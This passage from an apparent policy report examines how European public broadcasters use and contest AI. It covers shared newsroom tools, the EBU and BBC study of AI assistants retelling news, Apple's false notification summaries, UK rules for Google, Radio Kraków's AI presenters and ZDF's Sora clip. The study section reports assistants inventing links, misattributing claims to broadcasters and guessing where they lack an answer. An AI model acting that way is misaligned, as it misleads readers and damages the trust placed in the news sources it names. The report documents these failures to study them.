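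The EBU also has a shared tool, NEO, which uses news archives to answer questions. According to JournalismAI's *Beyond blue links*, Swedish Radio, SwissInfo and the Latvian broadcaster LSM have put versions of it on their websites. NEO shows editors which questions it could not answer because the archive had no suitable articles. A broadcaster might never get this information if its audience asked an outside AI assistant instead.

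Members that share a tool can question engineers who work for other public broadcasters and have less reason to keep their methods secret. They can also pool their test results. Changing the tool may be slower, because a feature that helps Latvian journalists has to compete with other members' requests. Joint projects may also include suppliers, such as Schwarz Digits in the AiDitor project.

Some broadcasters have helped create the underlying models. Norway's NRK was a data partner in NorLLM, a family of models for Norwegian and related languages, and Germany's WDR joined the consortium that produced Teuken-7B, which covers 24 European languages. Bourgeus and Komorowski find that most European projects treat media organisations as sources of data or future customers. GPT-NL in the Netherlands is an exception, as it has given news publishers a permanent say in how it uses their material and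 a way to share in its revenue. Bourgeus and Komorowski's report is part of a Flemish programme that is building its own models, so they may view such projects more favourably.

### The case for buying

Some of the people Simon interviewed did not see developing AI as a news organisation's job. One British executive asked why their organisation should not use the best technology on the market, and thought it neither could nor should build everything from scratch. Others compared the technology companies to utilities and valued their products' low cost, stability and ease of use. The argument for buying is a serious one for a public broadcaster, because money spent maintaining its own transcription system is not available for reporters, and the public gains nothing from an in-house tool that makes more mistakes than a commercial one.

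Large broadcasters also have some bargaining power because they have valuable archives, well-known names and thousands of potential users. Simon expected that early investors in AI could demand better terms, and Sorrentino and colleagues accept that large newsrooms can sometimes negotiate or avoid dependencies that smaller ones cannot. But this power seems limited, since one supplier was unwilling to explain its tool even to the BBC, the largest public broadcaster.

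A British data manager told Simon that he did not mind relying on one company's technology "as long as the price is right and the competition works". This condition is easier to meet for transcription than for archive systems. A newsroom can send the same recording to two transcription services and compare the results within minutes, but it cannot so easily replace a system that has organised its archive for five years. Buying transcription is usually sensible, provided the recording contains nothing too sensitive to send outside. A broadcaster that buys an archive system should at least make sure that it can take its data with it if it leaves.

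Sometimes broadcasters can find no suitable tool to buy. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, worked with the Ethiopian start-up Lesan AI on tools for Amharic, which has some 57 million speakers but, according to the EBU, no commercial tools. Building a tool does not always require a large model. BBC engineers trained a small system to recognise what Radio 5 Live should sound like and to raise an alert when the sound is distorted. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card.

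Smaller broadcasters could also bargain together. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a proposal for a Newsroom Tooling Alliance, through which news organisations would agree on terms for data use and functions before any of them built a product into its routines. A supplier can easily ignore one small broadcaster's request for 90 days' notice of a new model, but it would have more to lose by refusing thirty broadcasters.

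## AI assistants that retell public broadcasters' news

AI assistants answer the public's questions partly from broadcasters' journalism. Broadcasters did not choose these assistants, cannot withdraw them, and often have no contract with the companies behind them. They have more control over an AI tool they buy, because they have a contract with the supplier, however weak, and can stop using the tool.

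In 2025, about 7 per cent of people in a 48-country Reuters Institute survey got news from an AI assistant each week, as did 15 per cent of under-25s, according to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Many others read AI summaries in search results. Just over a third of UK adults told the BBC that they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

### From a news report to an answer

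An assistant with access to the web typically answers a question about the news in four steps. It searches for relevant pages (retrieval), picks out passages (selection), has a language model turn them into an answer (rewriting), and names or links to the sources (attribution). The model may also add something it learned in training, in which case that part of the answer may have no source page.

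Answers collected by the EBU and BBC show that AI assistants can fail both in choosing a source and in summarising it. When asked about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. When asked about China's exports, it used a Czech article based on a radio debate between two opposing views, but included only one of them.

ChatGPT seems to have made an error while rewriting source material to answer a question about climate change for VRT, a Belgian public broadcaster. According to its answer, climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11 per cent. In fact, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86 per cent.

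The AI assistant Perplexity misattributed a claim to GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster. It found nothing on GPB's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but answered that, according to GPB, he had not.

Matching these errors to steps involves some guesswork, because outsiders can see only parts of the process:

| Step | What the reader can see | What the broadcaster can see |
|---|---|---|
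| Retrieval | Any pages the assistant lists | Visits from a company's crawler, if it identifies itself |
| Selection | Nothing about what the assistant left out | Nothing |
| Rewriting | The finished answer | Nothing, unless someone shares the answer |
| Attribution | Any names and links | Visits from readers who click a link |

A reader can compare an assistant's answer with the original report if the answer includes a working link. The broadcaster doesn't see the answer, so it may never learn that the assistant has misquoted it.

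### What 271 journalists found

Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested how AI assistants used their news. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

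The broadcasters' journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They checked whether the facts and quotations were accurate, whether the cited sources supported the claims, and whether each answer separated opinion from fact. They also looked for opinions wrongly attributed to their organisation and for missing context. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

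Overall, 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Including minor issues, the figure was 81 per cent.

| Share of answers with significant issues | Any kind | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% |

Gemini accounts for many of the significant issues. Without it, the share of answers with significant sourcing problems falls from 31 to 18 per cent, and the share with any significant issue falls to about a third. But the four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant errors in 18 to 22 per cent of answers, so switching from Gemini to another assistant would have improved the sourcing but hardly changed the accuracy.

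Assistants also misrepresented the broadcasters. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's journalism, 15 per cent contained significant inaccuracies about it. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, although SVT had only reported other people's criticism. This error is more serious than a wrong date because SVT, as a public broadcaster, has a duty to be impartial.

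The journalists who rated the answers in the study may have been strict, because their employers compete with assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one over another, but not from judging all of them harshly. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26 to 67 per cent between broadcasters, which may partly be because their journalists applied different standards. Asking the assistants to use a broadcaster's sources may also have led Gemini to name broadcasters whose work it had not used.

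The organisers also did not compare the assistants' error rate with that of journalists. Still, they chose the questions without regard to difficulty, and a fifth of answers contained significant factual errors, which is a poor result for a news service.

The BBC ran a smaller test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent, even though the first round had used paid versions of some assistants. The companies have since replaced the models tested in 2025, so the study's percentages should not be taken as estimates for today's assistants. The EBU announced in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round seems to have followed.

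The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions in the 2025 study. OpenAI researchers quoted in the report suggest that training and testing reward a model for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty.

### Apple's summaries under the BBC's name

The BBC's best-known dispute of this kind was over an Apple summary of its news alerts. In December 2024 Apple introduced a feature in the UK that grouped several alerts from an app and summarised them on an iPhone's lock screen. The BBC had sent an alert about an angry outburst outside court by Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of a US health insurer. Apple's feature replaced this with a false headline under the name BBC News, "Luigi Mangione shoots himself".

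The same notification also included accurate summaries of two other BBC stories, about Syria and South Korea. A small icon showed that Apple had grouped the alerts, but a reader who did not recognise it could easily have thought the BBC had written the whole text.

Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, believed that Apple's model ran on the phone. If so, the BBC had no copy of the summary and depended on someone seeing it and taking a screenshot. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* includes such a screenshot but does not say who first noticed the error. A journalist at ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, had already pointed out a similar error in November, when a summary turned a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

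The BBC had written the original alert but could not correct Apple's version. It asked Apple to fix the problem, and Apple declined to comment publicly. Users could report a bad summary on their phones, but Apple did not disclose how many had done so.

On 3 January 2025 the feature produced two more false summaries of BBC alerts, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025). One was that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when the final had not yet been played. The other was that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

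Apple gave its first formal response the following Monday, more than three weeks after the BBC's complaint. It said the feature was optional and still in testing, and promised an update to make clearer which text came from its AI. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders objected that a label would transfer responsibility to users, who would have to work out whether the news was true. BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* also quotes the National Union of Journalists and Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, calling for the feature to be withdrawn.

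On 16 January, about five weeks after the BBC complained, Apple announced that it would temporarily suspend summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of its next software update. The announcement followed another faulty summary, this time of a Washington Post story. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple was working on improvements and that the BBC welcomed the pause.

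Apple brought news summaries back later in 2025 with iOS 26, the next major version of the iPhone's software. In a test version described in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, users had to turn the summaries on themselves. A red warning said that a summary might change a headline's meaning and that users should verify the information.

The BBC's power seems to have come mainly from publicity, helped by complaints from other news organisations and press groups. The error was unusually easy to publicise, because anyone could compare two short lines and see that one was false. A chatbot's answer about Hungarian democracy might take hours to check, and the next user might get a different one. A smaller broadcaster with the same complaint would probably attract less attention.

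### Blocking, licensing and suing

Broadcasters can try to keep their journalism out of assistants by blocking crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for technology companies. Many of the 22 broadcasters did this and lifted their blocks only for the 2025 test. OpenAI and Anthropic let websites block the crawlers that gather training data, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). But blocking those crawlers does not necessarily stop an assistant from retrieving articles when a user asks a question, so a broadcaster may need to block retrieval too.

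Even an effective block does not stop assistants from answering questions about events the broadcaster has covered. They can use Wikipedia, weaker news sites or other publishers' accounts of the broadcaster's stories. Radio-Canada, the French-language arm of Canada's public broadcaster, found that 58 per cent of the 108 sources ChatGPT cited were Wikipedia pages. The EBU and BBC do not know why, but suggest that a copyright lawsuit by CBC/Radio-Canada and other Canadian media against OpenAI may be the reason.

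Blocking AI assistants is therefore awkward for a broadcaster with a duty to serve everyone. It prevents some false attributions to the broadcaster and strengthens its position in negotiations, but it may leave people who rely on assistants with worse information. Allowing access also has drawbacks, since the assistant may garble the story and keep readers from visiting the broadcaster's site.

As a compromise, a broadcaster could license its work to an AI company and ask for payment, prominent links, a limit on how long an assistant may use an article, and a named person who must deal with errors. The EBU and BBC want clear attribution in an agreed format whenever a publisher authorises the use of its work. As with the AI that broadcasters buy for their newsrooms, getting such terms depends largely on how much the company needs the deal.

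Legal action can put pressure on a company that uses journalism without permission, but a copyright claim concerns copying and will not necessarily correct a false statement, such as one ChatGPT made about Merseyside Police. ChatGPT cited a BBC article for the claim that the force had reopened a murder investigation after Peter Sullivan's exoneration, but the article said the new investigation had begun while his appeal was under way. The BBC journalist who assessed the answer called it unfair to the police and thought such an error would lead to an editorial complaint.

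The EBU and BBC have also jointly asked AI companies to reduce errors quickly, publish their results by language and market, and enter a formal dialogue with news organisations. They published a toolkit that classifies the errors, which should help broadcasters describe faults precisely and companies test whether they have fixed them. Companies can ignore these requests, so the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism.

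### What Google must do in the UK

Blocking Google was especially difficult because its search crawler also gathered material for its AI. A publisher that wanted to stay in the ordinary search results had little choice over whether Google's AI used its work. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which allowed the CMA to impose special rules on the company.

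The CMA imposed those rules on 3 June 2026. Under its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their search content from its AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, and from other services such as Gemini. Google may not demote publishers in ordinary search results for doing so. It must also explain how it uses their content, give them figures on views and clicks, and take reasonable steps to attribute their work clearly and accurately in search.

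Most of the requirement was due to take effect in early December 2026. Google has until early March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI features in search. A broadcaster could then leave its explainers available but withhold a live report on an earthquake, the kind of fast-changing story that assistants handled badly in the 2025 study.

The rules apply to answers shown to users in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. ZDF can therefore use them to keep its journalism out of Google's AI answers in the UK, but not in Germany, where the CMA has no authority. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google intends to offer its opt-out controls worldwide. The European Commission is also investigating Google's use of online content for AI.

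The CMA's attribution rule covers Google's AI features in search but not the separate Gemini assistant, which had by far the worst sourcing results in the EBU and BBC study. A broadcaster can withhold its content from Gemini, but if it allows access, the rule does not require Google to credit the broadcaster accurately in Gemini's answers.

Google had argued that it already had good reasons to attribute sources, and that a stricter rule might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones. It also opposed publishing measures of how factual its answers were, saying this would reveal sensitive information to rivals and would not help publishers. The CMA dropped that proposal, partly because readers could not compare Google with competitors that disclosed nothing. Google still has to explain what it does to ensure and measure factual accuracy.

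Some respondents also wanted a formal process for correcting misattributed content. Google replied that its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons dealt with systematic problems. The CMA accepted that these buttons had limitations, including that publishers cannot see the feedback data. But it considered a special complaints process too burdensome for an index of billions of websites. A publisher that remains dissatisfied can withdraw the affected content.

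This lets broadcasters refuse the use of their work but gives them little means of contesting how it is used. If an AI Overview misreports a BBC article, the BBC can remove the article from future overviews, but no one is required to consider a correction. The same false claim may even remain after the article is withdrawn, supported by another source. CMA rules announced later in June require Google to rank businesses fairly, including in AI Overviews, and to provide ways to raise concerns. These may help a broadcaster that believes Google has ranked it unfairly, but that is a different complaint from being misquoted.

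The requirement should still improve broadcasters' bargaining position, since Google can no longer make their visibility in ordinary search depend on letting its AI use their content. The CMA plans to monitor deals between publishers and Google, and may propose further measures if it thinks the exchange remains unfair. It also expects to examine how many links Google's AI answers provide and whether users trust them.

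### What a misled reader can do

A reader's first option is to open the source, but in the 2025 study 42 per cent of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Several assistants also invented links, some of them to broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK feared that readers who followed such a link and found nothing would think it had quietly removed a story.

Only 1 per cent of users clicked a source cited in an AI Overview, according to Pew Research Center research quoted by 陳 (2026) in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*. Even a conscientious reader would struggle to check everything, since the journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

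If an audience member finds an error, she can press a feedback button, but this falls short of a complaints procedure because she may get no reply and has no way of knowing whether anyone changed anything. She can also complain to the broadcaster named in the answer. Its staff can tell her what they actually reported and add her example to their evidence against the company behind the assistant, but they cannot correct the assistant.

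A public broadcaster may lose audience trust because of an AI assistant's error, even though it did not make the error and could not see or correct it. In the BBC's audience research, 42 per cent of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

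## Public objections to AI on air in Kraków and at ZDF

Although a broadcaster cannot withdraw an AI assistant that misquotes it, it can take its own AI off the air. Radio Kraków in Poland did so in October 2024 and ZDF in Germany in February 2026, each within a week of the first public objections. Radio Kraków had announced that it was using AI, and listeners objected to that decision. ZDF presented an AI-generated video as footage of a real event, even though the video carried the watermark of the software that made it.

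### What AI did at OFF Radio Kraków

Radio Kraków, a state-owned regional broadcaster, has run a small digital channel for alternative music and independent culture, OFF Radio Kraków, since 2015. On 21 October 2024 it announced that OFF would relaunch the next day as Poland's "first radio station created almost entirely by artificial intelligence", according to Notes from Poland's *Controversy after Polish radio station replaces human presenters with AI* (2024).

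The channel had three invented presenters. Emilia "Emi" Nowak was supposedly a 20-year-old journalism student, Jakub "Kuba" Zieliński a 22-year-old acoustic engineering student, and Alex Szulc a 23-year-old who had recently studied psychology. The station planned to give each presenter two hours every weekday and a weekly music show.

The slogan exaggerated what AI did. Radio Kraków explains on its launch page that living people still made the programme with AI tools, though the page's web address still contains the words "almost entirely". Marcin Pulit, the editor-in-chief, made the same correction on launch day in an interview, Radio Kraków's *Redaktor naczelny Radia Kraków nie zamierzam nikogo zastępować sztuczną inteligencją*. The station's accounts divide the work like this:

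| Part of the programme | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Presenters | Wrote the characters' profiles | Generated their faces and voices |
| Spoken texts | Supplied material and checked the drafts | Drafted the texts and read them aloud |
| Music | Supervised the selection | Suggested what young people might like |
| Interview with a dead poet | Wrote the questions | Proposed the answers and imitated her voice |

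Other accounts differ on whether AI wrote the texts. According to The Decoder's *Polish radio station ends AI presenter test after public backlash*, journalists wrote them and AI only supplied the voices. In *Sztuczna inteligencja w radiu regionalnym i lokalnym*, a book on AI in Polish local radio, Pethe and Gołuchowski (2025) first write that AI generated the conversations live, but later that the virtual presenters only voiced texts prepared in advance. In *Polish radio station has texts and moderation created by AI*, heise online wrote that the station's descriptions left it unclear whether "Kuba" also chose the music and handled the transitions between tracks.

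The station's account is the most detailed and probably the most reliable, although Pulit had a reason to emphasise the human work once people were angry. CyberDefence24, a Polish cybersecurity site, complained that the station had not named the AI model or the data behind it. So listeners could know that OFF used AI but had little chance of finding out why a presenter said a particular thing.

### The interview with Wisława Szymborska

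On the first afternoon, "Emi" interviewed a synthetic version of Wisława Szymborska, the Polish poet and Nobel laureate who died in 2012. They discussed the South Korean novelist Han Kang's 2024 Nobel Prize in Literature.

Radio Kraków had asked permission from the foundation that looks after Szymborska's estate. Pulit said that Michał Rusinek, who heads the foundation, saw the interview in advance and asked for changes, and that the station made them. Rusinek defended the broadcast as a kind of joke that the poet would probably have enjoyed, and said that nobody had been deceived. However, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, he later reportedly called the interview "horrible" and said it made Szymborska sound bland and naive.

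Critics objected despite his consent. Aleksandra Przegalińska, an AI researcher at Kozminski University in Warsaw, said that the poet herself could not intervene. She wanted a ban on digitally reviving the dead.

A post on X during the broadcast complained that listeners had no indication that the words were generated by AI and were not Szymborska's. Pulit said the station labelled such material as fully as it could. He added that another newsroom had suggested there might be too few labels, and he promised to add more.

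Pethe and Gołuchowski go further and argue that the station told listeners only after the event. Monday's announcement seems to contradict this, since it described the AI presenters before they went on air. But an announcement on a website does not help listeners who tune in halfway through an interview. Tadeusz Kowalski, a member of the National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT), Poland's broadcasting regulator, pointed out that informing the audience can be harder on radio than on television, where a label can stay on the screen.

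### A dozen contributors and a petition

About a dozen people worked on OFF until the end of August 2024, when Radio Kraków ended their contracts. Some had been there for almost ten years. One of them, the journalist and film critic Mateusz Demski, had interviewed Ukrainians fleeing the war. He accused the station of replacing him and his colleagues with AI.

Pulit denied this in Radio Kraków's *Oświadczenie Redaktora Naczelnego Radia Kraków* (2024). He wrote that the programmes' presenters were mainly outside contributors with one show a week each. An analysis early that year had found that OFF's audience was close to zero and most of its programmes overlapped with those on the broadcaster's other channels. The idea of using AI had come up while the station was planning a new format.

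An audience survey from 2018–19 supports part of his account. OFF had a 0.2 per cent share of listening in its region, although it was still the most popular digital-only station there. Pulit also said the 2024 Nobel Prizes had strengthened his team's interest in the experiment. The physics prize, which went to AI pioneers, came more than a month after the contracts ended.

Still, his explanation does not fully answer Demski's complaint. Low ratings may explain why the contributors left, but AI made it easier to fill the schedule for a time without hiring anyone else. Outsiders had not seen the station's analysis, so they could not judge how much each factor mattered.

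Demski started an online petition that asked Radio Kraków to restore the channel's previous form and criticised Pulit for acting without consulting the public. It had more than 8,200 signatures when Notes from Poland reported on the launch. Demski told the Associated Press that it had more than 15,000 by Wednesday morning (ABC News, *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'*). The final count was 24,553.

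The petitioners addressed four national institutions: the culture ministry, the human rights ombudsman, the KRRiT and the Media Ethics Council, which comments on journalistic conduct. Their responses varied:

- **The culture ministry** sent CyberDefence24 a general statement about the risks of AI in the media, without saying whether it approved of replacing journalists' programmes.
- **The KRRiT's members** disagreed with one another. Kowalski thought the station had not crossed any line. Marzena Paczuska asked the culture ministry to ban public media from replacing journalists with AI. The chairman, Maciej Świrski, accused Pulit of using a lack of licence-fee money as a false excuse.
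- **The Media Ethics Council** does not seem to have published a position, according to Pethe and Gołuchowski.

Politicians reacted faster. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister and a deputy prime minister, wrote on launch day that AI must serve people and that "certain boundaries are being crossed more and more". His deputy, Dariusz Standerski, asked the station whether it had met the basic requirements of the EU's AI Act. Neither could simply order Pulit to change a programme, and public broadcasters would have good reason to worry if ministers had that power.

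### Why the station stopped after a week

Pulit ended the experiment on Monday 28 October, six days after the launch, although he had planned for it to last up to three months. In his closing statement, *Czego dowiedzieliśmy się o AI i nas samych*, he wrote that the station had already collected so many observations that there was no point in going on. He said the experiment had achieved its aim of starting a debate, and blamed "post-truth" for the reaction to a project he considered transparent.

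He did not say the protest had changed his mind, but that is the most likely explanation. In the first week the station was still planning another interview, with Józef Piłsudski, the Polish leader who died in 1935, for Independence Day on 11 November. The station is also unlikely to have answered in six days of broadcasting the questions it had expected to study for up to three months.

Pulit said academic research was part of the project's purpose and named a professor at Kozminski University and a group from the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. A Jagiellonian spokesman told CyberDefence24 that the university had no institutional agreement with the station, and that there was only a verbal agreement between Pulit and a retired professor. The experiment may have been useful to researchers, but these arrangements provided weak outside supervision.

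The protest only partly met the definition of contesting a use of AI. Pulit could stop the experiment, and he answered the petition on the first day, saying he agreed with many of the petitioners' fears about the technology. But they could not make him accept their argument or use it to explain his decision. They also wanted the channel's old form back, but he ended the AI programmes without saying whether the former contributors could return. OFF went back to a mainly music format and later had human presenters again.

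Daria Gosek-Popiołek, a member of parliament, submitted a question to the government the day after the shutdown. In reply, the culture minister, Hanna Wróblewska, confirmed that the ministry had received reports about AI replacing OFF's journalists. Another MP, Rafał Komarewicz, asked whether the project was part of a wider strategy for public radio. He submitted a formal question about AI in public media in October 2025, according to a reply by Cienkowska, a later culture minister.

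### A day of cloned voices in Switzerland

Eighteen months before the Kraków launch, the Swiss public station Couleur 3 used AI much more extensively without a comparable protest. On 27 April 2023, from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m., clones of its presenters' voices read AI-written scripts, and AI composed some of the music. Antoine Multone, the station's head, described the day in the Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station*.

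Couleur 3, part of RTS, did not warn listeners. The programmes had their usual format and familiar voices, but something sounded slightly wrong. The station waited to see how people would react and revealed the experiment at noon, six hours after it began. Some listeners wanted the humans back, while others were impressed.

Radio Kraków was more open in advance than Couleur 3, since it announced its AI presenters a day ahead. Advance disclosure alone therefore cannot explain the different reactions. A more likely reason is that the Swiss presenters still had their jobs. Multone said he had talked to his staff at length because he feared they would be scared, and that about half were. The Swiss experiment also ended at seven the same evening, so listeners who hated it did not have to put up with it for long.

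Preparation took three months. The staff checked every script before broadcast, mainly because they were afraid of putting false news on air. Multone, the manager, thought the cloned voices were excellent but the comedy wasn't funny, and many listeners told the station that they wanted human company from radio. He says everyone on the team was happy and proud afterwards, though some of the staff might have described it differently.

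Another Polish station's experience also suggests that the circumstances matter more than the technology. Radio Piekary put an AI presenter called Basia on air in the summer of 2023 and said in each announcement that she was artificial. Pethe and Gołuchowski found that 28 of 244 Facebook comments about her (11 per cent) were negative. Of 247 posts about OFF, 145 (59 per cent) were negative.

The difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the posts about OFF were replies to Demski and other critics, while some of Basia's admirers were taking part in a competition on Radio Piekary's page. Even so, people who objected to OFF repeatedly mentioned the lost jobs, and some complained about the use of public money. Better labels would not have answered either objection.

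### A watermark on the evening news

ZDF's mistake was in a report about raids by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The first version, which ZDF says was accurate, aired on the programme "Mittagsmagazin" on 13 February 2026. It was longer than the version with the mistake.

ZDF's New York correspondent then adapted the report for the Sunday edition of "heute journal", the flagship evening news programme, and added two clips from the internet. One seemed to show ICE officers taking a mother away from her children. It was made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and had a visible Sora watermark. The other clip was real but had nothing to do with ICE. It showed police in Florida leading away a boy who had threatened a school shooting in 2022.

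*ZDF*, an article on the German technology site heise online, lists clues besides the watermark: blurred details, an invented official crest and a generic uniform. The supposed officer also showed his face. As the clip played, the narrator said that ICE takes children away from their parents.

The "heute journal" editors approved the report. According to heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco*, ZDF later said the editors should have noticed the AI scene, but did not explain who had approved it, why the correspondent had changed the earlier version, or who had requested the change. Those answers would help show whether the editors had enough time to check the new pictures.

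This differs from deferring to an AI tool's output, because the correspondent had apparently found the clip online and had not asked AI to produce anything. ZDF's *Guiding principles for the use of Generative AI* make editorial departments responsible for using such tools, but a journalist looking for footage of a raid may not think she is using AI.

ZDF had also had a warning in January, when fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found that it had carried an AI-generated image supposedly showing Nicolás Maduro, the former president of Venezuela, after US soldiers captured him. AFP described this finding in The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images*.

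### From a "technical error" to an apology

People outside ZDF drew attention to the video. On Monday an account called ÖRR Blog asked on X why the programme had used a video with a Sora watermark. The post appears in Brussels Signal's *Liars German national TV caught using AI images of fake ICE arrest* (2026), a hostile article cited here only as a record of the question. iRights.Lab's *Prompt Ausgabe Februar 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a German digital policy think tank, reports that ZDF apologised and removed the video after repeated public criticism.

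ZDF first blamed a "technical error", saying on Monday that the AI images should have carried a label, which had gone missing when staff transferred the report. A spokesperson told heise online that the report was about a climate of fear created by both real and AI-generated images. This implied that somebody at ZDF had known the clip was AI-generated and had used it on purpose.

The presenter had told viewers in her introduction that not every video of ICE operations was real, which gave this explanation a little support. But the report did not discuss fakes, and its narration presented the scene as genuine. When ZDF corrected the online version, it cut the scene instead of adding the missing label. It also cut the Florida clip, which had a problem that an AI label would not have fixed.

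On Tuesday afternoon ZDF admitted that using the AI scene without a label and context broke its rules, and that the other clip came from 2022. Anne Gellinek, its head of news, apologised, and ZDF removed the report from all its platforms. She repeated the apology on "heute journal" that evening.

With a correct label, viewers would have known that the clip was artificial, but they would still have seen an invented family in a report about real arrests. ZDF needed somebody to notice the watermark and remove the clip.

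### The recall and the five-point plan

On 20 February, five days after the broadcast, ZDF recalled the correspondent with immediate effect. Bettina Schausten, the editor-in-chief, said that ignoring journalistic rules had considerably damaged the credibility of ZDF's reporting. ZDF also stressed that the presenter had not known about the errors.

ZDF's leaders later took a plan to its Television Council, the supervisory body that elects the broadcaster's director-general. osna.fm's *Himmler Re‑elected as ZDF Director Amid AI‑Video Scandal, Vows Comprehensive Verification Overhaul* describes four of its measures. Particle.news' *ZDF Unveils Five-Point Plan After AI Imagery Failures in ‘heute journal’* adds an early-warning system. The five points correspond quite closely to the ways the February report went wrong:

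| What went wrong | What ZDF planned |
|---|---|
| The correspondent used clips from the internet | A binding order of preference for outside sources |
| Nobody established where the clips came from | Stronger skills in verifying pictures |
| Nobody acted on the watermark | More knowledge of AI among editorial staff |
| "heute journal" approved the report | Approval procedures suited to digital risks |
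| Outsiders raised the alarm in public | A stronger internal early-warning system |

Particle.news' *ZDF Re-Elects Norbert Himmler as Intendant With Strong Council Vote* also mentions mandatory training and a requirement to document where all footage comes from. The documentation requirement may be the most useful part of the package, because an editor with two minutes to approve a report can see that a clip's source is missing even if she cannot tell that the clip is fake. This requirement would also have exposed the Florida clip, while AI training would not have.

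Whether training would have kept the Sora clip off air depends on what happened on Sunday. If the editors overlooked the watermark, they needed more time or a more careful routine. If they saw the word "Sora" without knowing what it meant, training would help. But ZDF's first explanation suggested that someone knew the clip was artificial and still used it. That would be a failure of judgement, which a course on spotting AI would do little to prevent. ZDF has not publicly clarified which of these happened.

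Stricter sourcing has a drawback too. At the council meeting, Nathanael Liminski, the media minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, said that ZDF should not show pictures in the news without having authentic originals. Journalists often depend on bystanders' videos to show what police do when no camera crew is present. If ZDF applied his rule strictly, it could lose genuine footage along with the fakes, unless it could trace the people who filmed the videos.

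### Where the blame fell

The correspondent chose the clips and could have left them out, so it was fair to hold her responsible. She was not in a "moral crumple zone", where a person is blamed for errors beyond their control. But by ZDF's account the editors who approved the report also failed, and ZDF did not make clear in its public explanation who they were. The director-general, Norbert Himmler, won re-election with 48 of the council's 53 votes.

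If ZDF punished only the person who introduced the mistake, it would give correspondents a strong reason to check their footage and approving editors a weaker one. ZDF's plan to change its approval procedures suggests that its leaders saw the problem went beyond one person. They may also have dealt with the editors privately.

Much of the anger in Kraków was directed at Pulit, who clearly had control. He was both the editor-in-chief and the liquidator of the company, which had been in formal liquidation since December 2023. Commenters demanded that he resign or that the government dismiss him. Others blamed AI for taking the jobs. Dominika Kaczorowska-Spychalska, who heads a technology centre at the University of Łódź, replied that the people who had chosen the station's new strategy were responsible. The contributors had no say in that strategy and had lost their programmes before anyone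 outside the station was paying attention.

Formal complaints had little to do with either outcome. The first ones about the Kraków experiment reached the KRRiT at about the time Pulit ended it. German viewers can complain formally to ZDF's Television Council, as the welfare campaign group Sanktionsfrei did over a documentary in May 2026 (*Programmbeschwerde gem. § 25 der ZDF-Satzung*). But ZDF apologised for the AI video two days after broadcasting it, probably before such a complaint could have been decided.

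Protest was faster because anyone could understand what had happened. People could describe a synthetic poet or a watermark in a news report in a short post on X. Someone who suspected that a recommender system was neglecting a region would probably need to file a formal complaint with a body that could demand the broadcaster's data.

Public pressure also led to changes in the programmes, but the public did not get all the facts. The petitioners in Kraków did not receive the audience analysis that Pulit gave as his reason for ending the contracts. ZDF gave viewers an apology and a corrected report, but its explanation left out who had approved the original and why the correspondent had needed to change a report that was already accurate.

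## The European Union's disclosure rule and the German labelling guidelines

When Radio Kraków put AI presenters on air in 2024 and ZDF broadcast its AI-generated clip in February 2026, the EU's AI Act did not yet require broadcasters to tell their audiences about such uses of AI. Article 50 of the Act, which sets out when people must be told that they are dealing with AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50(4) covers much of what a newsroom publishes, but makes a large exception for text that somebody has checked.

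### What Article 50(4) requires

The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, which use one professionally. A broadcaster that uses a language model to summarise its news is a deployer. If it also offers the public its own chatbot, it is that chatbot's provider and must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

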